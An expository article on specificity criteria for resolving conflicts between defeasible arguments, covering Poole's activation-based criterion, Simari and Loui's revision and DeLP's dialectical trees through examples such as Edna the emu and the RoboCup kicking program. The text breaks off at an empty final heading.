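# Specificity criteria for comparing conflicting defeasible arguments

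## What is a defeasible argument, and what makes one more specific?

Defeasible reasoning is reasoning from premises that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will usually conclude that Tweety flies, but will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the subject goes back to Aristotle, whose *Topics* collects arguments from generalizations that hold only "for the most part". Roderick Chisholm and John Pollock took it up again in the twentieth century to explain how appearances justify beliefs (what looks red is presumably red, unless the light is red). Researchers in artificial intelligence needed it from the 1960s on, because a program that reasons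 about everyday situations has to presume, for example, that most things stay as they are.

Rules with exceptions, or defaults, can contradict each other, so two people can start from the same facts, apply only rules they both accept, and reach opposite conclusions. A specificity criterion compares the two arguments and favours the one that rests on more specific information. It uses only the structure of the arguments, not figures on how reliable each rule is. Dung and Son (2001), in *An argument-based approach to reasoning with specificity*, point out that this preference is a general principle for resolving conflicts between defaults, rather than knowledge about a particular subject such as penguins.

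### Facts, rules and arguments

The standard example comes from Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*. Edna is an emu. Emus are birds, birds fly, and emus do not fly. In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and x for any individual:

- Fact: emu(edna)
- Strict rule: emu(x) ⇒ bird(x)
- Defaults: bird(x) → flies(x), and emu(x) → ¬flies(x)

A fact is a statement that is true of the particular case. A strict rule is general and has no exceptions. A default, or defeasible rule, is also general but allows exceptions. For example, "birds fly" is a default, and Poole lists emus, penguins, roast ducks and little chicks as exceptions. Replacing the variable x in a rule with an individual, such as Edna, gives an instance of that rule.

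A derivation is a sequence of statements, each of which is either a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions all appear earlier in the sequence. One derivation goes from "Edna is an emu" to the intermediate claim "Edna is a bird" by the strict rule, and from there to "Edna flies" by a default. Another goes from "Edna is an emu" to "Edna does not fly" in a single step.

An argument consists of the default instances used in a derivation, together with the conclusion. It leaves out everything the two sides share. The bird argument consists of the instance bird(edna) → flies(edna) and the conclusion flies(edna), and the emu argument consists of emu(edna) → ¬flies(edna) and the conclusion ¬flies(edna). García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming: An Argumentative Approach*, present DeLP, a rule language for building, comparing and deciding between conflicting arguments. They add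 two conditions: an argument must not contradict the facts and strict rules, and it must contain no default that its conclusion does not need. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013), in *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, drop both conditions for generality.

Two defeasible arguments can compete only if each is consistent with the facts and strict rules. In Poole's first version of the example, "emus do not fly" is a strict rule. The facts and strict rules then imply that Edna does not fly, so the argument that Edna flies because birds fly contradicts them and cannot be used. If "emus do not fly" is a default instead, each argument is consistent with everything known about Edna, but the two contradict each other. Poole compares a set of default instances to a scientific theory, and here two theories fit the facts but make opposite predictions. Almost everyone prefers the theory that predicts Edna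 does not fly, but it is difficult to explain why in a way that also applies to other rules.

One argument can also attack an intermediate step of another. In an example from García and Simari, Tina is a chicken, and one default is that whatever flies nests in trees. The argument that Tina nests in trees depends on the claim that she flies. The default "chickens do not fly" supports an attack on that claim, although it has nothing to do with nests.

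### The first repairs

Researchers ran into the problem before they had a criterion for it. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, lets a reasoner draw a default's conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes. Applying defaults this way until no more apply produces a set of beliefs called an extension, and Reiter meant every extension to be an acceptable view of the world. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, then showed that harmless-looking defaults can produce an unacceptable extension. In their example, university students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students are typically not employed. For any student, these defaults yield one extension in which she has no job and another in which she has one. Reiter and Criscuolo removed the second extension by rewriting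 the default about adults so that it applies only when it is consistent to assume that the adult is not a student.

The rewriting works, but it has drawbacks. Reiter and Criscuolo themselves warned that a theory with such defaults may have no extension. Poole objected that whoever writes "birds fly" must know every more specific rule that might override it, and must revise the general rule whenever a new exception turns up. Delgrande and Schaub observe in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that default logic leaves the user to "hand-code" specificity, and that two of its main rivals, circumscription and autoepistemic logic, don't take specificity into account.

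Semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between classes, chose between conflicting conclusions by following the shortest path. Brachman and Levesque (2005) show how this can go wrong with the example of Clyde, a fat royal elephant. Elephants are gray, but royal elephants are not. The path from Clyde through "fat royal elephant" and "royal elephant" to "not gray" has three links, while the path that continues through "elephant" to "gray" has four, so the shortest path gives the right answer. Adding a direct link from Clyde to "elephant" creates a two-link path to "gray" and reverses the answer, even though the other links already imply the new one. Brachman and Levesque also draw a network in which a path of 856 links competes with one of 857. Adding two links to the shorter path changes the conclusion, even though there was no reason to consider either path more specific.

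David Touretzky's inferential distance (1984) fixed this problem by checking whether one class lies on a path to the other, instead of counting links. "Royal elephant" is nearer to Clyde than "elephant" is because a path from Clyde to "elephant" runs through "royal elephant", and the redundant link doesn't remove that path. In the network with the two long paths, neither class lies on a path to the other, so neither is nearer and the conflict remains unresolved. These are the right answers, but they are hard to compute. *The Tractability of Path-Based Inheritance* proves that Touretzky's notion of inheritance is NP-hard (no method is fast on every network unless P = NP), even for networks without cycles or ambiguity.

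### Activation

Inferential distance requires a network, and many rules do not fit into one. A rule may have several conditions, or a complicated formula as its conclusion. Poole wanted a definition based on logical consequence instead of the structure of a network, so he considered what one could conclude if one knew less about the case.

Someone who knew only that Edna is a bird could make the bird argument but not the emu argument, because nothing would show that Edna is an emu. Someone who knew only that she is an emu could make both, because the strict rule supplies "Edna is a bird". So any information that is enough for the emu argument is also enough for the bird argument, but not the reverse.

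An activation set for an argument is a set of statements that is enough to derive the argument's conclusion, given the strict rules and the argument's own defaults but, in the words of *The RatioLog Project* (2015), "without using any additional contingent facts". Roughly, one argument is more specific than another if every set that activates it also activates the other, and strictly more specific if the reverse does not hold. This leaves out some details. For example, Poole's formal definition has to exclude the trivial case in which we simply assume the emu argument's conclusion, that Edna does not fly, and so don't need the default to derive it.

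Why set aside the facts of the case and keep the strict rules? The Edna example comes out differently under each choice.

| What stays in place during the test | Supposing only "Edna is an emu" | Supposing only "Edna is a bird" |
|---|---|---|
| The strict rule, without the case's facts | Both arguments go through | Only the bird argument goes through |
| The strict rule and the case's facts | Both go through | Both go through |
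| Neither | Only the emu argument goes through | Only the bird argument goes through |

If the facts are kept, Edna is an emu whatever one supposes, so both arguments always succeed and cannot be told apart. If the strict rule is removed, nothing connects emus to birds, and each argument succeeds in some cases where the other fails. Only the arrangement in the top row distinguishes the two arguments in the way one would intuitively expect.

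There is also a principled reason to set aside the facts of the case but keep the general rules. Poole divides knowledge into necessary facts, which are true in every case, and contingent facts, which happen to be true in this one. Someone reasoning about emus can sensibly ask what would follow if Edna were only a bird, but not what would follow if emus were not birds. Wirth and Stolzenburg add that people do not usually write defaults with one concrete situation in mind, so the facts of that situation should not affect how specific a default is. They keep all the strict rules, which are the general knowledge that links one condition to another. The outcome does depend on what the rule writer treats as general knowledge. Somebody who recorded "if Edna is an emu, she is a bird" as a fact peculiar to this case would lose it during the test and get the result in the bottom row.

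In the everyday sense that Wirth and Stolzenburg describe, one condition is more specific than another if the things that meet it form a subclass of the things that meet the other. Being an emu is more specific than being a bird, for example, because emus are a subclass of birds. Adding a condition also narrows a class. García and Simari extend their example of Tina the chicken with the fact that she is scared and a default that scared chickens fly. "Tina is a chicken" is enough to activate the argument that she does not fly, but the argument that she flies also needs "Tina is scared". The argument that she flies is therefore strictly more specific, so the conclusion is that Tina flies.

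Two arguments are incomparable if neither is more specific than the other, which is often the case. In Poole's example, Dick is both a Republican and a Quaker. Republicans typically favour defence, and people who favour defence are typically not pacifists, but Quakers typically are pacifists. Knowing only that Dick is a Republican activates the argument that he is not a pacifist, and knowing only that he is a Quaker activates the argument that he is. Neither argument is therefore more specific, and Poole leaves the ambiguity unresolved in such cases.

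A comparison is transitive if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. Wirth and Stolzenburg regard transitivity as indispensable. If the argument for beer is more specific than the argument for wine, and the argument for wine is more specific than the argument for vodka, then the argument for beer should also be more specific than the argument for vodka. A partial order is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked but never ties two different items. Specificity can produce ties, since two arguments may have exactly the same activation sets, but this does little harm.

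### Priorities by hand and priorities from the rules

The rules themselves determined that "emus do not fly" outranks "birds fly", without anyone having to declare it. Dung and Son call this implicit specificity and contrast it with explicit specificity, where the user supplies the priorities. John McCarthy's prioritized circumscription and Gerhard Brewka's prioritized default logic are explicit. Poole's criterion is an early attempt at implicit specificity, and Simari and Loui, and Geffner and Pearl, later proposed their own. For Loui (1986), the attraction was that one can order competing extensions "with mere implicit knowledge".

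For García and Simari, the advantage of specificity is that the programmer writes down what is true of birds and chickens, and the system works out which rule gives way. But specificity can't settle every conflict. In one of their examples, a share in the company Acme has a good price, which is a reason to buy. Acme is also merging with another company, which makes it risky, and this is a reason not to buy. The price alone activates one argument and the merger alone activates the other, so the two are incomparable, just as in Dick's case. They use the example to illustrate a different criterion, in which the programmer states that the default about risky companies outranks the default about good prices. DeLP accepts either criterion because it builds arguments before comparing them.

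Much current work takes the order as given. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (June 2026) includes a preference relation over arguments in the definition of a framework. In ASPIC+, a widely used scheme for building arguments from strict and defeasible rules, that relation usually comes from preferences among the rules and premises, according to *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025). One popular method ranks arguments by their weakest links. Someone must still specify which rules take priority over others, or find a way to derive those priorities from the rules themselves.

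## How does Poole's criterion pick the most specific explanation?

Poole derives the priorities from the rules without changing the logic. He treats a default as an ordinary sentence of first-order logic that one may adopt as a hypothesis, whereas Reiter had made each default a new kind of inference rule. Someone who accepts the default "birds fly" may assume "if Edna is a bird, then Edna flies", unless something known about Edna rules it out.

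### Defaults as hypotheses

Let F be everything known for certain and Δ the set of defaults. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and ∪ joins two sets of sentences. A conclusion g is explainable if there is a set D of instances of defaults from Δ such that:

- F ∪ D ⊨ g, and
- F ∪ D is consistent.

D is then the theory that explains g. The pair ⟨D, g⟩, which Poole calls a solution, is what earlier paragraphs called an argument.

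Poole compares two arguments by splitting F into necessary facts Fn (the strict rules) and contingent facts Fc (the facts of the case). He likens Fn to the links of the network in NETL, Scott Fahlman's semantic network system, and Fc to the nodes where a query starts its search. In *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, Poole (1990) called these "background" and "contingent" knowledge, and argued that a default reasoner cannot handle specificity without separating them.

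### Three conditions on a test fact

The comparison replaces Fc with an imagined fact, which Poole calls a possible fact and writes as Fp. "Test fact" describes its role better. Prakken (1993) points out in *An argumentation framework in default logic* that Fp need not be among the facts of the case.

Take two arguments, A = ⟨D1, g1⟩ and B = ⟨D2, g2⟩. A is more general than B if at least one test fact Fp meets all three of these conditions:

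1. Fp ∪ D1 ∪ Fn ⊨ g1
2. Fp ∪ D2 ∪ Fn ⊭ g2
3. Fp ∪ D2 ∪ Fn ⊭ g1

The first two conditions describe a situation in which one knows enough to reach A's conclusion using A's defaults, but too little to reach B's conclusion using B's defaults.

The third condition excludes test facts that yield A's conclusion, g1, without A's defaults. The obvious example is g1 itself. It always meets the first condition, because g1 follows from g1. When the two conclusions contradict each other, it normally meets the second as well, since supposing that Edna flies does not show that she doesn't. Without the third condition, then, practically every argument would be more general than every argument against it, and the criterion would never pick one as more specific. The third condition excludes g1 because g1 follows from itself whatever defaults B contributes.

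Poole then defines "more specific" as the negation of "more general", so A is more specific than B if no test fact meets the three conditions. In other words, every test fact that activates A also activates B, except possibly those from which B's defaults yield A's conclusion. A is strictly more specific than B if A is more specific than B and B is not more specific than A.

Because the definition is a negation, two arguments can stand in four relations:

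| Is A more general than B? | Is B more general than A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A is strictly more specific and wins |
| Yes | No | B is strictly more specific and wins |
| Yes | Yes | Neither is more specific: the two are incomparable |
| No | No | Each is more specific than the other: a tie |

Poole's system returns an ambiguous answer in the last two rows. Poole also produces a tie in the student example by turning "adults are employed" into a strict rule. The wording varies between authors. Prakken says "more specific" where Poole would say that the other argument is more general. Prakken therefore describes incomparable arguments as each more specific than the other, although his strict relation agrees with Poole's.

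### Edna, line by line

In Poole's notation, the strict rule of the emu example is emu(x) ⊃ bird(x), where ⊃ is the ordinary "if … then" of logic. The two default instances are bird(edna) ⊃ flies(edna) and emu(edna) ⊃ ¬flies(edna). Three test facts determine which explanation is more specific.

| Test fact | What follows with the bird default | What follows with the emu default |
|---|---|---|
| bird(edna) | flies(edna) | nothing about flying |
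| emu(edna) | flies(edna) | ¬flies(edna) |
| ¬flies(edna) | ¬flies(edna), the test fact itself | ¬flies(edna), the test fact itself |

To see whether the bird argument is more general, suppose bird(edna). The bird default gives flies(edna), which meets the first condition. The emu default gives neither ¬flies(edna) nor flies(edna), so the second and third conditions hold too. The bird argument is therefore more general than the emu argument.

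In the other direction, the emu argument is more general than the bird argument only if some test fact yields ¬flies(edna) with the emu default and meets the other two conditions. One candidate is emu(edna), but the strict rule turns it into bird(edna), and the bird default then gives flies(edna), so the second condition fails. The other candidate is ¬flies(edna). It meets the first condition trivially, and it meets the second because the bird default cannot derive flies(edna) from it. It fails the third because ¬flies(edna) still follows when the bird default replaces the emu default. Neither candidate meets all three conditions, so the emu argument is not more general than the bird argument.

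The emu argument is therefore strictly more specific, and the preferred conclusion is that Edna does not fly. (Poole's own summary of this example attaches each theory to the other's conclusion, which is a slip. His working supports the result given here.)

Poole says that the only facts from which the emu default yields ¬flies(edna) are emu(edna), ¬flies(edna), and whatever implies one of them. This overlooks disjunctions, such as "Edna is an emu or does not fly." With the emu default, she does not fly in either case. With the bird default, she flies in the first case but not in the second, so nothing follows about whether she flies. All three conditions therefore hold, the emu argument becomes more general, and the two arguments tie. To get the intended answer, one has to limit test facts to literals (simple statements such as bird(edna) and their negations) and conjunctions of literals.

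Wirth and Stolzenburg set such a limit in the relation P1, their restatement of the criterion in *A Series of Revisions of David Poole's Specificity*. Their test sets contain only literals derivable from the facts of the case, the strict rules and all the defaults together. With Edna the emu and a second bird, Tweety, six literals qualify, which gives 64 sets to try. The emu argument also wins under their version.

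### Dick: each argument more general than the other

Dick is both a Republican and a Quaker, and each of these facts activates only one of the two arguments. The Quaker default yields neither "pacifist" nor "not a pacifist" from "Dick is a Republican", so this test fact meets the third condition as well as the first two. The same goes for "Dick is a Quaker" and the Republican defaults. Each argument is therefore more general than the other, as in the third row of the table of results.

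When neither explanation is preferred, a reasoner can still make some predictions. Poole's *Explanation and Prediction* considers this situation using a fuller version of the case, in which Dick is both a Republican and a Quaker. Republicans are hawks, Quakers are doves, and nobody is both a hawk and a dove. Hawks support the Star Wars missile defence programme, hawks and doves are both politically motivated, and Quakers are religious. One could pick a side, but the opposite prediction would be equally justified. One could discard every default that some argument contradicts, which leaves only the prediction that Dick is religious. Or one could treat the conflict as a bug in the rules and ask their author to fix it. Poole chooses to predict whatever holds in every extension. Dick is then religious and politically motivated, and he is either a dove or a hawk who supports Star Wars. This seems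 right, since his political motivation does not depend on which side he takes.

### Randy: ranking answers that do not conflict

The three conditions don't require g1 and g2 to contradict each other. Poole shows this with the example of Randy, who is at an emu farm. By default, anything at the emu farm is an emu, the answer for a bird is "flies", and the answer for an emu is "runs". A strict rule makes all emus birds. Another default, "soothsaying", has no conditions, and there is a strict rule under which soothsaying implies saying whatever the answer is. The fact that Randy is at the farm is enough to explain both saying "Randy runs" and saying "Randy flies", which could both be true of the same animal.

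Supposing only that Randy is a bird activates the argument for "flies" but not the one for "runs", so the "flies" argument is more general. "Randy is an emu" and "Randy is at the emu farm" activate both arguments, so neither shows the reverse. The intermediate claim that the answer for Randy is "runs" activates only the "runs" argument, so it passes the first two conditions. But the "flies" argument also assumes soothsaying, and with that assumption the claim yields "say that Randy runs", so it fails the third condition. Poole's system therefore prefers to say that Randy runs.

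The third condition therefore excludes both the bare conclusion and any test fact that leads to it by assumptions the rival argument shares. If the "flies" argument had reached its answer without soothsaying, this test fact would not have been excluded and the two answers would have been incomparable.

### Why Poole calls the criterion semantic

Poole wanted a definition that people could understand and justify "independently of any implementation". His three conditions depend only on what follows from what, so replacing the strict rules with others that have the same logical consequences doesn't change the result of any comparison.

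The redundant link that made the shortest-path method fail for Clyde the elephant does no harm here, because "Clyde is an elephant" is a fact of the case and the comparison sets those facts aside. A redundant strict rule is harmless too, because it adds no consequences. Poole says that his definition gives a meaning to Touretzky's inferential distance when all the knowledge forms a network, with membership of the wider class as the test fact that shows one argument to be more general. The definition also accepts arbitrary formulas and a mixture of strict rules and defaults.

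A drawback of treating defaults as sentences is that anyone who writes a default also commits to its contrapositive, whether or not they intend to. For example, "if Edna is an emu, she does not fly" is logically equivalent to "if Edna flies, she is not an emu."

### The contrast with Reiter

Poole's defaults are close to Reiter's normal defaults, the simplest kind in default logic. Reiter treats "birds fly" as an inference rule that leads only from "x is a bird" to "x flies", while Poole treats it as a sentence, which also allows the inference from "x does not fly" to "x is not a bird". In *Explanation and Prediction*, Poole recalls that his version exactly matches a Reiter default that has no precondition and whose conclusion is the whole sentence "if x is a bird, then x flies".

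Reiter applies defaults until no more apply, so an extension about Edna also contains whatever the defaults imply about Tweety. But Poole means his theories to be minimal, with only the instances that explain one conclusion, which makes them small enough to compare.

Some contrapositive conclusions are desirable. Given only that Tweety is a bird, Poole's system can conclude that she flies and therefore is not an emu. But it can also explain that an individual is not an emu given no information about that individual. If the individual were an emu, it would also be a bird, so the default that birds fly would contradict the default that emus don't. Both defaults can be kept only if the individual is not an emu. If every kind of bird were exceptional in some respect, there would be an argument for each kind that Tweety does not belong to it, although she must belong to one of them.

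Roos (2022), in *On Resolving Conflicts Between Arguments*, argues that contraposing a default is invalid in general. People with a driving licence may normally drive. If John may not drive, it does not follow that he has no licence, since he might be drunk or have collected too many speeding tickets. Contraposition also fails for probabilities. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 adults have a licence and that 950 of those 990 may currently drive. About 96 percent of licence holders may then drive, but 40 of the 50 people who may not drive also have a licence, so the contrapositive is right only 20 percent of the time. Roos makes an exception for causal rules, because if one thing normally causes another and the effect is absent, the cause is presumably absent too.

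Prakken uses a legal example against several theories, including Poole's. A university library may remove people who misbehave, but it may not remove professors, and the law faculty counts snoring as misbehaviour. Bob is a professor who snores. Prakken finds it natural to say that Bob is misbehaving and that the only dispute is whether the library may remove him. With contraposition, however, one can also argue that Bob is not misbehaving, because he is a professor and so the library may not remove him. Poole's criterion does not rule out this strange argument. "Bob snores" activates only the argument that he is misbehaving, and "Bob is a professor" activates only the argument that he isn't, so the two arguments are incomparable.

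Poole weighs these drawbacks against the system's modularity. One can add a rule without changing the others, which Reiter and Criscuolo could not do. McCarthy's abnormality conditions let one list the exceptions separately, but the general rule still has to mention abnormality. In Poole's system one just adds the more specific default. For example, if Republican Quakers turned out to be typically pacifists, adding that default would create a new argument that Dick is a pacifist. "Dick is a Republican" activates the old argument against his pacifism but not the new one, while any test fact that activates the new argument also activates the old one, except for facts that assume he is a pacifist. The new argument is therefore strictly more specific, and the defaults about Republicans and Quakers stay unchanged.

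### Where the criterion stops

Poole thought that what makes one theory better than another might vary from domain to domain, and he did not offer the criterion as a general account. In diagnosis, the theory is itself the answer, because a doctor already knows the symptoms and wants to know which disease explains them. In machine learning, the preference can reverse, because the goal is to find the most general theory, within some constraints, that explains the observations. Other domains may have specialist knowledge about which explanation is better. Poole later listed specificity, probability and considerations of time as information that could decide between conflicting explanations. He also reported in 1985 that combining winning arguments can produce an argument that no longer wins, a result he called "seemingly unintuitive".

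Prakken finds another gap, which is that the definition applies only to final conclusions. Suppose the Edna example also includes the defaults that animals typically do not nest in trees and that birds that fly typically do, along with the strict rule that birds are animals. One argument says that Edna is a bird, so she flies, so she nests in trees. The opposing argument says that she is an animal, so she does not nest in trees. Supposing only that Edna is an animal activates the second argument but not the first. Every test fact that activates the first also activates the second, because it makes her a bird and therefore an animal, unless it simply assumes that she nests in trees. Poole's definition therefore makes the first argument strictly more specific and favors the conclusion that Edna nests in trees, even though she is an emu.

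But that argument rests on the claim that Edna flies, which the argument from her being an emu has already defeated. Prakken solves this by comparing arguments step by step as they are built, and by abandoning an argument as soon as one of its intermediate claims has a strictly more specific counterargument.

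## What did Simari and Loui change, and how does the comparison settle a dispute?

Poole's criterion compares two arguments at a time, but the dispute over Edna's nest involves three. The third, the emu argument, defeats a claim that one of the other two depends on. To settle the dispute, a reasoner also needs a rule for what to believe when one argument beats another and then loses to a third.

Pollock had supplied such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a conclusion is warranted if an ultimately undefeated argument from one's evidence supports it. In *A Mathematical Treatment of Defeasible Reasoning and its Implementation* (1992), Simari and Loui combined this idea with Poole's, using a method Simari had proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Poole's comparison determines which of two conflicting arguments is better, and Pollock's notion of warrant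 determines what to believe once all the comparisons are made. DeLP developed from their system.

### One changed condition

Poole's third condition excludes any test fact that yields A's conclusion with the help of B's defaults, but Simari and Loui exclude a test fact only if it yields that conclusion with the strict rules alone.

Let Fn again be the strict rules, and let T be the set of literals derivable from the facts, the strict rules and all the defaults together. The symbol ⊢ means "yields, by applying rules from condition to conclusion". Then A = ⟨D1, g1⟩ is more specific than B = ⟨D2, g2⟩ if every set H of literals from T that meets these two conditions:

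1. H ∪ D1 ∪ Fn ⊢ g1
2. H ∪ Fn ⊬ g1

also activates B, which means that H ∪ D2 ∪ Fn ⊢ g2. As before, A is strictly more specific if the reverse does not hold.

Wirth and Stolzenburg label this relation P2 and call it the standard version. In *Computing Generalized Specificity*, Stolzenburg, García and colleagues (2003) call the second line the non-triviality condition. This condition limits the comparison to test sets that do not yield A's conclusion without A's own defaults.

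Under P2, whether a test set is trivial for A no longer depends on the opposing argument B. Wirth and Stolzenburg find this more natural because it makes specificity more like a weight. The change also makes the criterion slightly harder to satisfy. Whatever follows from H and the strict rules still follows when B's defaults are added, so Poole's condition excludes every test set that the new one excludes, and sometimes more. An argument that is more specific under P2 is therefore also more specific under P1, but not always the other way round.

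The change alters a result in Poole's example of Randy at the emu farm, although Wirth and Stolzenburg had not come across such an example. Poole's third condition excludes one test fact, that the answer for Randy is "runs", only because the "flies" argument also assumes soothsaying. Under P2 that assumption makes no difference, so the test fact counts and the two arguments become incomparable. This does not affect DeLP, which compares arguments only when they conflict, because someone can say both "runs" and "flies".

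P1 and P2 both mishandle arguments that need no defaults. In Wirth and Stolzenburg's example, someone is thirsty, a strict rule leads from thirst to having a drink, and a default leads from thirst to having a beer. The drink argument has no defaults to contribute, so no test set can meet both conditions for it, and it automatically counts as more specific than the beer argument. But the beer argument also counts as more specific, because any set that activates it non-trivially contains "thirsty", which already leads to a drink. The two tie, although the drink argument should win because it needs no defaults. P3 adds a condition that makes it win.

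Simari and Loui also defined a kind of equality between arguments. As García and Simari state it, two arguments are equi-specific if they use exactly the same defaults and each conclusion follows from the other given the facts and strict rules. For example, if strict rules make "flightless" equivalent to "does not fly", the emu default supports two equi-specific arguments about Edna. Equi-specific arguments can never conflict, so this relation does not cover every tie. Simari and Loui combined it with strict specificity to define "at least as specific". They claimed in a lemma that this puts the classes of equi-specific arguments in a transitive order, but Wirth and Stolzenburg later showed that the lemma is false.

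### The soccer program

Stolzenburg and colleagues wanted to program agents for RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, where an agent has to cope with contradictory knowledge. Their example is about who kicks the ball. A libero is a defender who plays behind the others and has no particular opponent to mark.

- Facts: libero(diego), eager(diego), goalie(oli)
- Strict rules: libero(x) ⇒ player(x), goalie(x) ⇒ player(x), goalie(x) ⇒ ¬kick(x)
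- Defaults: player(x) → kick(x), libero(x) → ¬kick(x), libero(x) ∧ eager(x) → kick(x)

In DeLP, an argument must be consistent with the facts and strict rules and contain no unnecessary defaults. The consistency requirement settles whether Oli, the goalie, kicks. He is a player, so a default supports the conclusion that he kicks, but a strict rule implies that he doesn't. The derivation that uses the default is therefore not an argument. The conclusion that he doesn't kick has an argument with no defaults, and García and Simari prove that no argument can attack an argument without defaults.

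DeLP's rules also run only from condition to conclusion. This removes Prakken's strange argument that Bob, the snoring professor, is not misbehaving, because that argument needs a contrapositive.

Three arguments about whether Diego kicks each use a single default. The player and eager arguments conclude that he does, and the libero argument concludes that he does not. Comparing them means dropping the facts, keeping the strict rules and supposing various things about him.

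| Supposed about Diego | Player argument: he kicks | Libero argument: he does not | Eager argument: he kicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a player | Activated | No | No |
| He is a libero | Activated | Activated | No |
| He is eager | No | No | No |
| He is an eager libero | Activated | Activated | Activated |

The eager argument is strictly more specific than the libero argument. Any set that activates the eager argument non-trivially must contain both "libero" and "eager", because no strict rule leads to either. Such a set also activates the libero argument, which needs only "libero". The reverse fails because {libero(diego)} activates the libero argument but not the eager one.

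The libero argument is strictly more specific than the player argument. Any set that activates the libero argument non-trivially contains "libero". A strict rule then yields "player", and the player default yields "kicks", so the set also activates the player argument. The reverse does not hold, because {player(diego)} activates only the player argument. The non-triviality condition excludes {¬kick(diego)}, which yields the libero argument's conclusion without activating the player argument. If that set counted, the libero argument would not be more specific.

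The eager argument is also strictly more specific than the player argument, although both conclude that Diego kicks. Specificity can rank arguments that agree, but DeLP does not use such rankings.

### "More precise" and "more concise"

García and Simari describe the criterion as favouring arguments that are "more precise" or "more concise". A more precise argument uses more information. The eager argument is more precise than the libero argument because it has two conditions instead of one. A more concise argument is more direct. The libero argument is more concise than the player argument because it goes straight from "libero" to its conclusion, without first deriving that Diego is a player.

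These labels are useful, but the criterion does not count conditions or steps. Stolzenburg and colleagues show this for conditions with an abstract program, illustrated here with emus. Suppose the defaults are that emus run and that emus that are birds do not run, and a strict rule makes every emu a bird. The second default has an extra condition, but "Edna is an emu" activates both arguments, so they tie. If the strict rule is replaced with the plain fact that Edna is a bird, "Edna is an emu" activates only the first argument during the test, and the second becomes strictly more specific. The result changes without anyone editing a priority, which a system with fixed priorities between rules would require.

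Conciseness is harder to define. Stolzenburg and colleagues explain it as "less use of defeasible information", but the player and libero arguments each use one default, and the extra step in the player argument is a strict rule. Wirth and Stolzenburg could not find a formal definition. On their account, an argument that requires the condition of a strict rule ("libero") beats one that needs only the rule's conclusion ("player").

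That preference makes sense only if some players are not liberos, which the rule "liberos are players" does not state. Wirth and Stolzenburg therefore suggest a convention that programmers add the reverse of a strict rule whenever the reverse also holds. If someone added "players are liberos" to the soccer program, {player(diego)} would activate the libero argument too, and the libero and player arguments would tie.

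### Attack and defeat

A subargument is an argument whose defaults all belong to a larger argument. One argument attacks another if its conclusion disagrees with that of any of the other's subarguments. Two statements disagree if the facts and strict rules make them contradictory, so they need not be direct negations. For example, "Dick is a hawk" and "Dick is a dove" disagree if, under strict rules, hawks favour a larger army and doves oppose one. García and Simari note that d-Prolog, Donald Nute's earlier language for defeasible rules, can miss such conflicts because it looks for a rule with the exact opposite conclusion.

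DeLP then compares the attacker with the subargument it attacks, not with the whole argument:

- If the attacker is strictly more specific, it is a proper defeater.
- If neither is strictly more specific, the attacker is a blocking defeater.
- If the subargument is strictly more specific, the attack fails.

All of these attacks are what Pollock called rebutting, because they give a reason to believe the opposite of something the other argument claims. Pollock also described undercutting defeaters, which only give a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. For example, learning that an object is lit by red light undercuts the inference from "it looks red" to "it is red" without giving any reason to think the object is another colour.

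Comparing subarguments solves the problem of Edna's nest. The emu argument is strictly more specific than the subargument that she flies, so it is a proper defeater of the whole nesting argument.

### The dialectical tree

DeLP builds a dialectical tree to determine whether an argument is ultimately undefeated. That argument is the root, and the children of each argument in the tree are its defeaters. DeLP then marks the tree from the bottom up. An argument with no children is undefeated. Any other argument is defeated if at least one of its children is undefeated, and undefeated otherwise. A conclusion is warranted if at least one argument for it is undefeated at the root of its own tree.

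Suppose the query is whether Diego kicks, and DeLP starts with the player argument.

1. The libero argument attacks the player argument and is strictly more specific, so it goes below it as a proper defeater.
2. The player and eager arguments both attack the libero argument. The player argument is less specific, so its attack fails. The eager argument is strictly more specific, so it goes below the libero argument as a proper defeater.
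3. Only the libero argument attacks the eager argument, and it is less specific, so nothing goes below the eager argument.

The eager argument is therefore undefeated. It defeats the libero argument, the only defeater of the player argument, so the player argument is reinstated as undefeated. The conclusion that Diego kicks is warranted, and DeLP answers YES if asked whether he kicks and NO if asked whether he refrains from kicking. If Diego were not eager, there would be no eager argument, the libero argument would be undefeated, and the two answers would be swapped.

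DeLP's two other answers are UNDECIDED, when neither the statement nor its negation is warranted, and UNKNOWN, when the statement does not occur in the program's language.

A tree could go on forever if the same arguments kept defeating one another, so García and Simari restrict each path from the root. A path must be finite, and no argument on it may repeat an earlier argument or part of one. The arguments on the root's side must be consistent with each other, and so must those on the opposing side. Only a proper defeater may follow a blocking defeater.

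García and Simari explain the last restriction with Hobbes, who is a tiger, a baby and a pet. By default, tigers are dangerous, but babies and pets are not. Each default gives an argument, and the baby and pet arguments are each incomparable with the tiger argument. Without the restriction, the tiger argument would block the baby argument, the pet argument would block the tiger argument, and the baby argument would be reinstated. Hobbes would count as not dangerous just because two arguments supported that conclusion and one opposed it. With the restriction, the pet argument cannot be used to reinstate the baby argument, and the answer is UNDECIDED.

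A blocking defeater can still reinstate an argument whose only defeater is a proper one. In another of their examples, people who live in Chicago typically have a gun, but pacifists who live there typically don't. Nixon lives in Chicago and, like Dick, is both a Quaker and a Republican, so the arguments for and against his being a pacifist are incomparable. The argument that he has no gun is strictly more specific than the argument that he has one, but it depends on his being a pacifist. The argument that he isn't a pacifist, because he is a Republican, blocks it at that point, so DeLP concludes that Nixon has a gun. Several other systems leave undecided not only whether he is a pacifist but also whether he has a gun, because they let a "zombie" argument, too weak to establish its own conclusion, continue to block others.

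### A replaceable criterion

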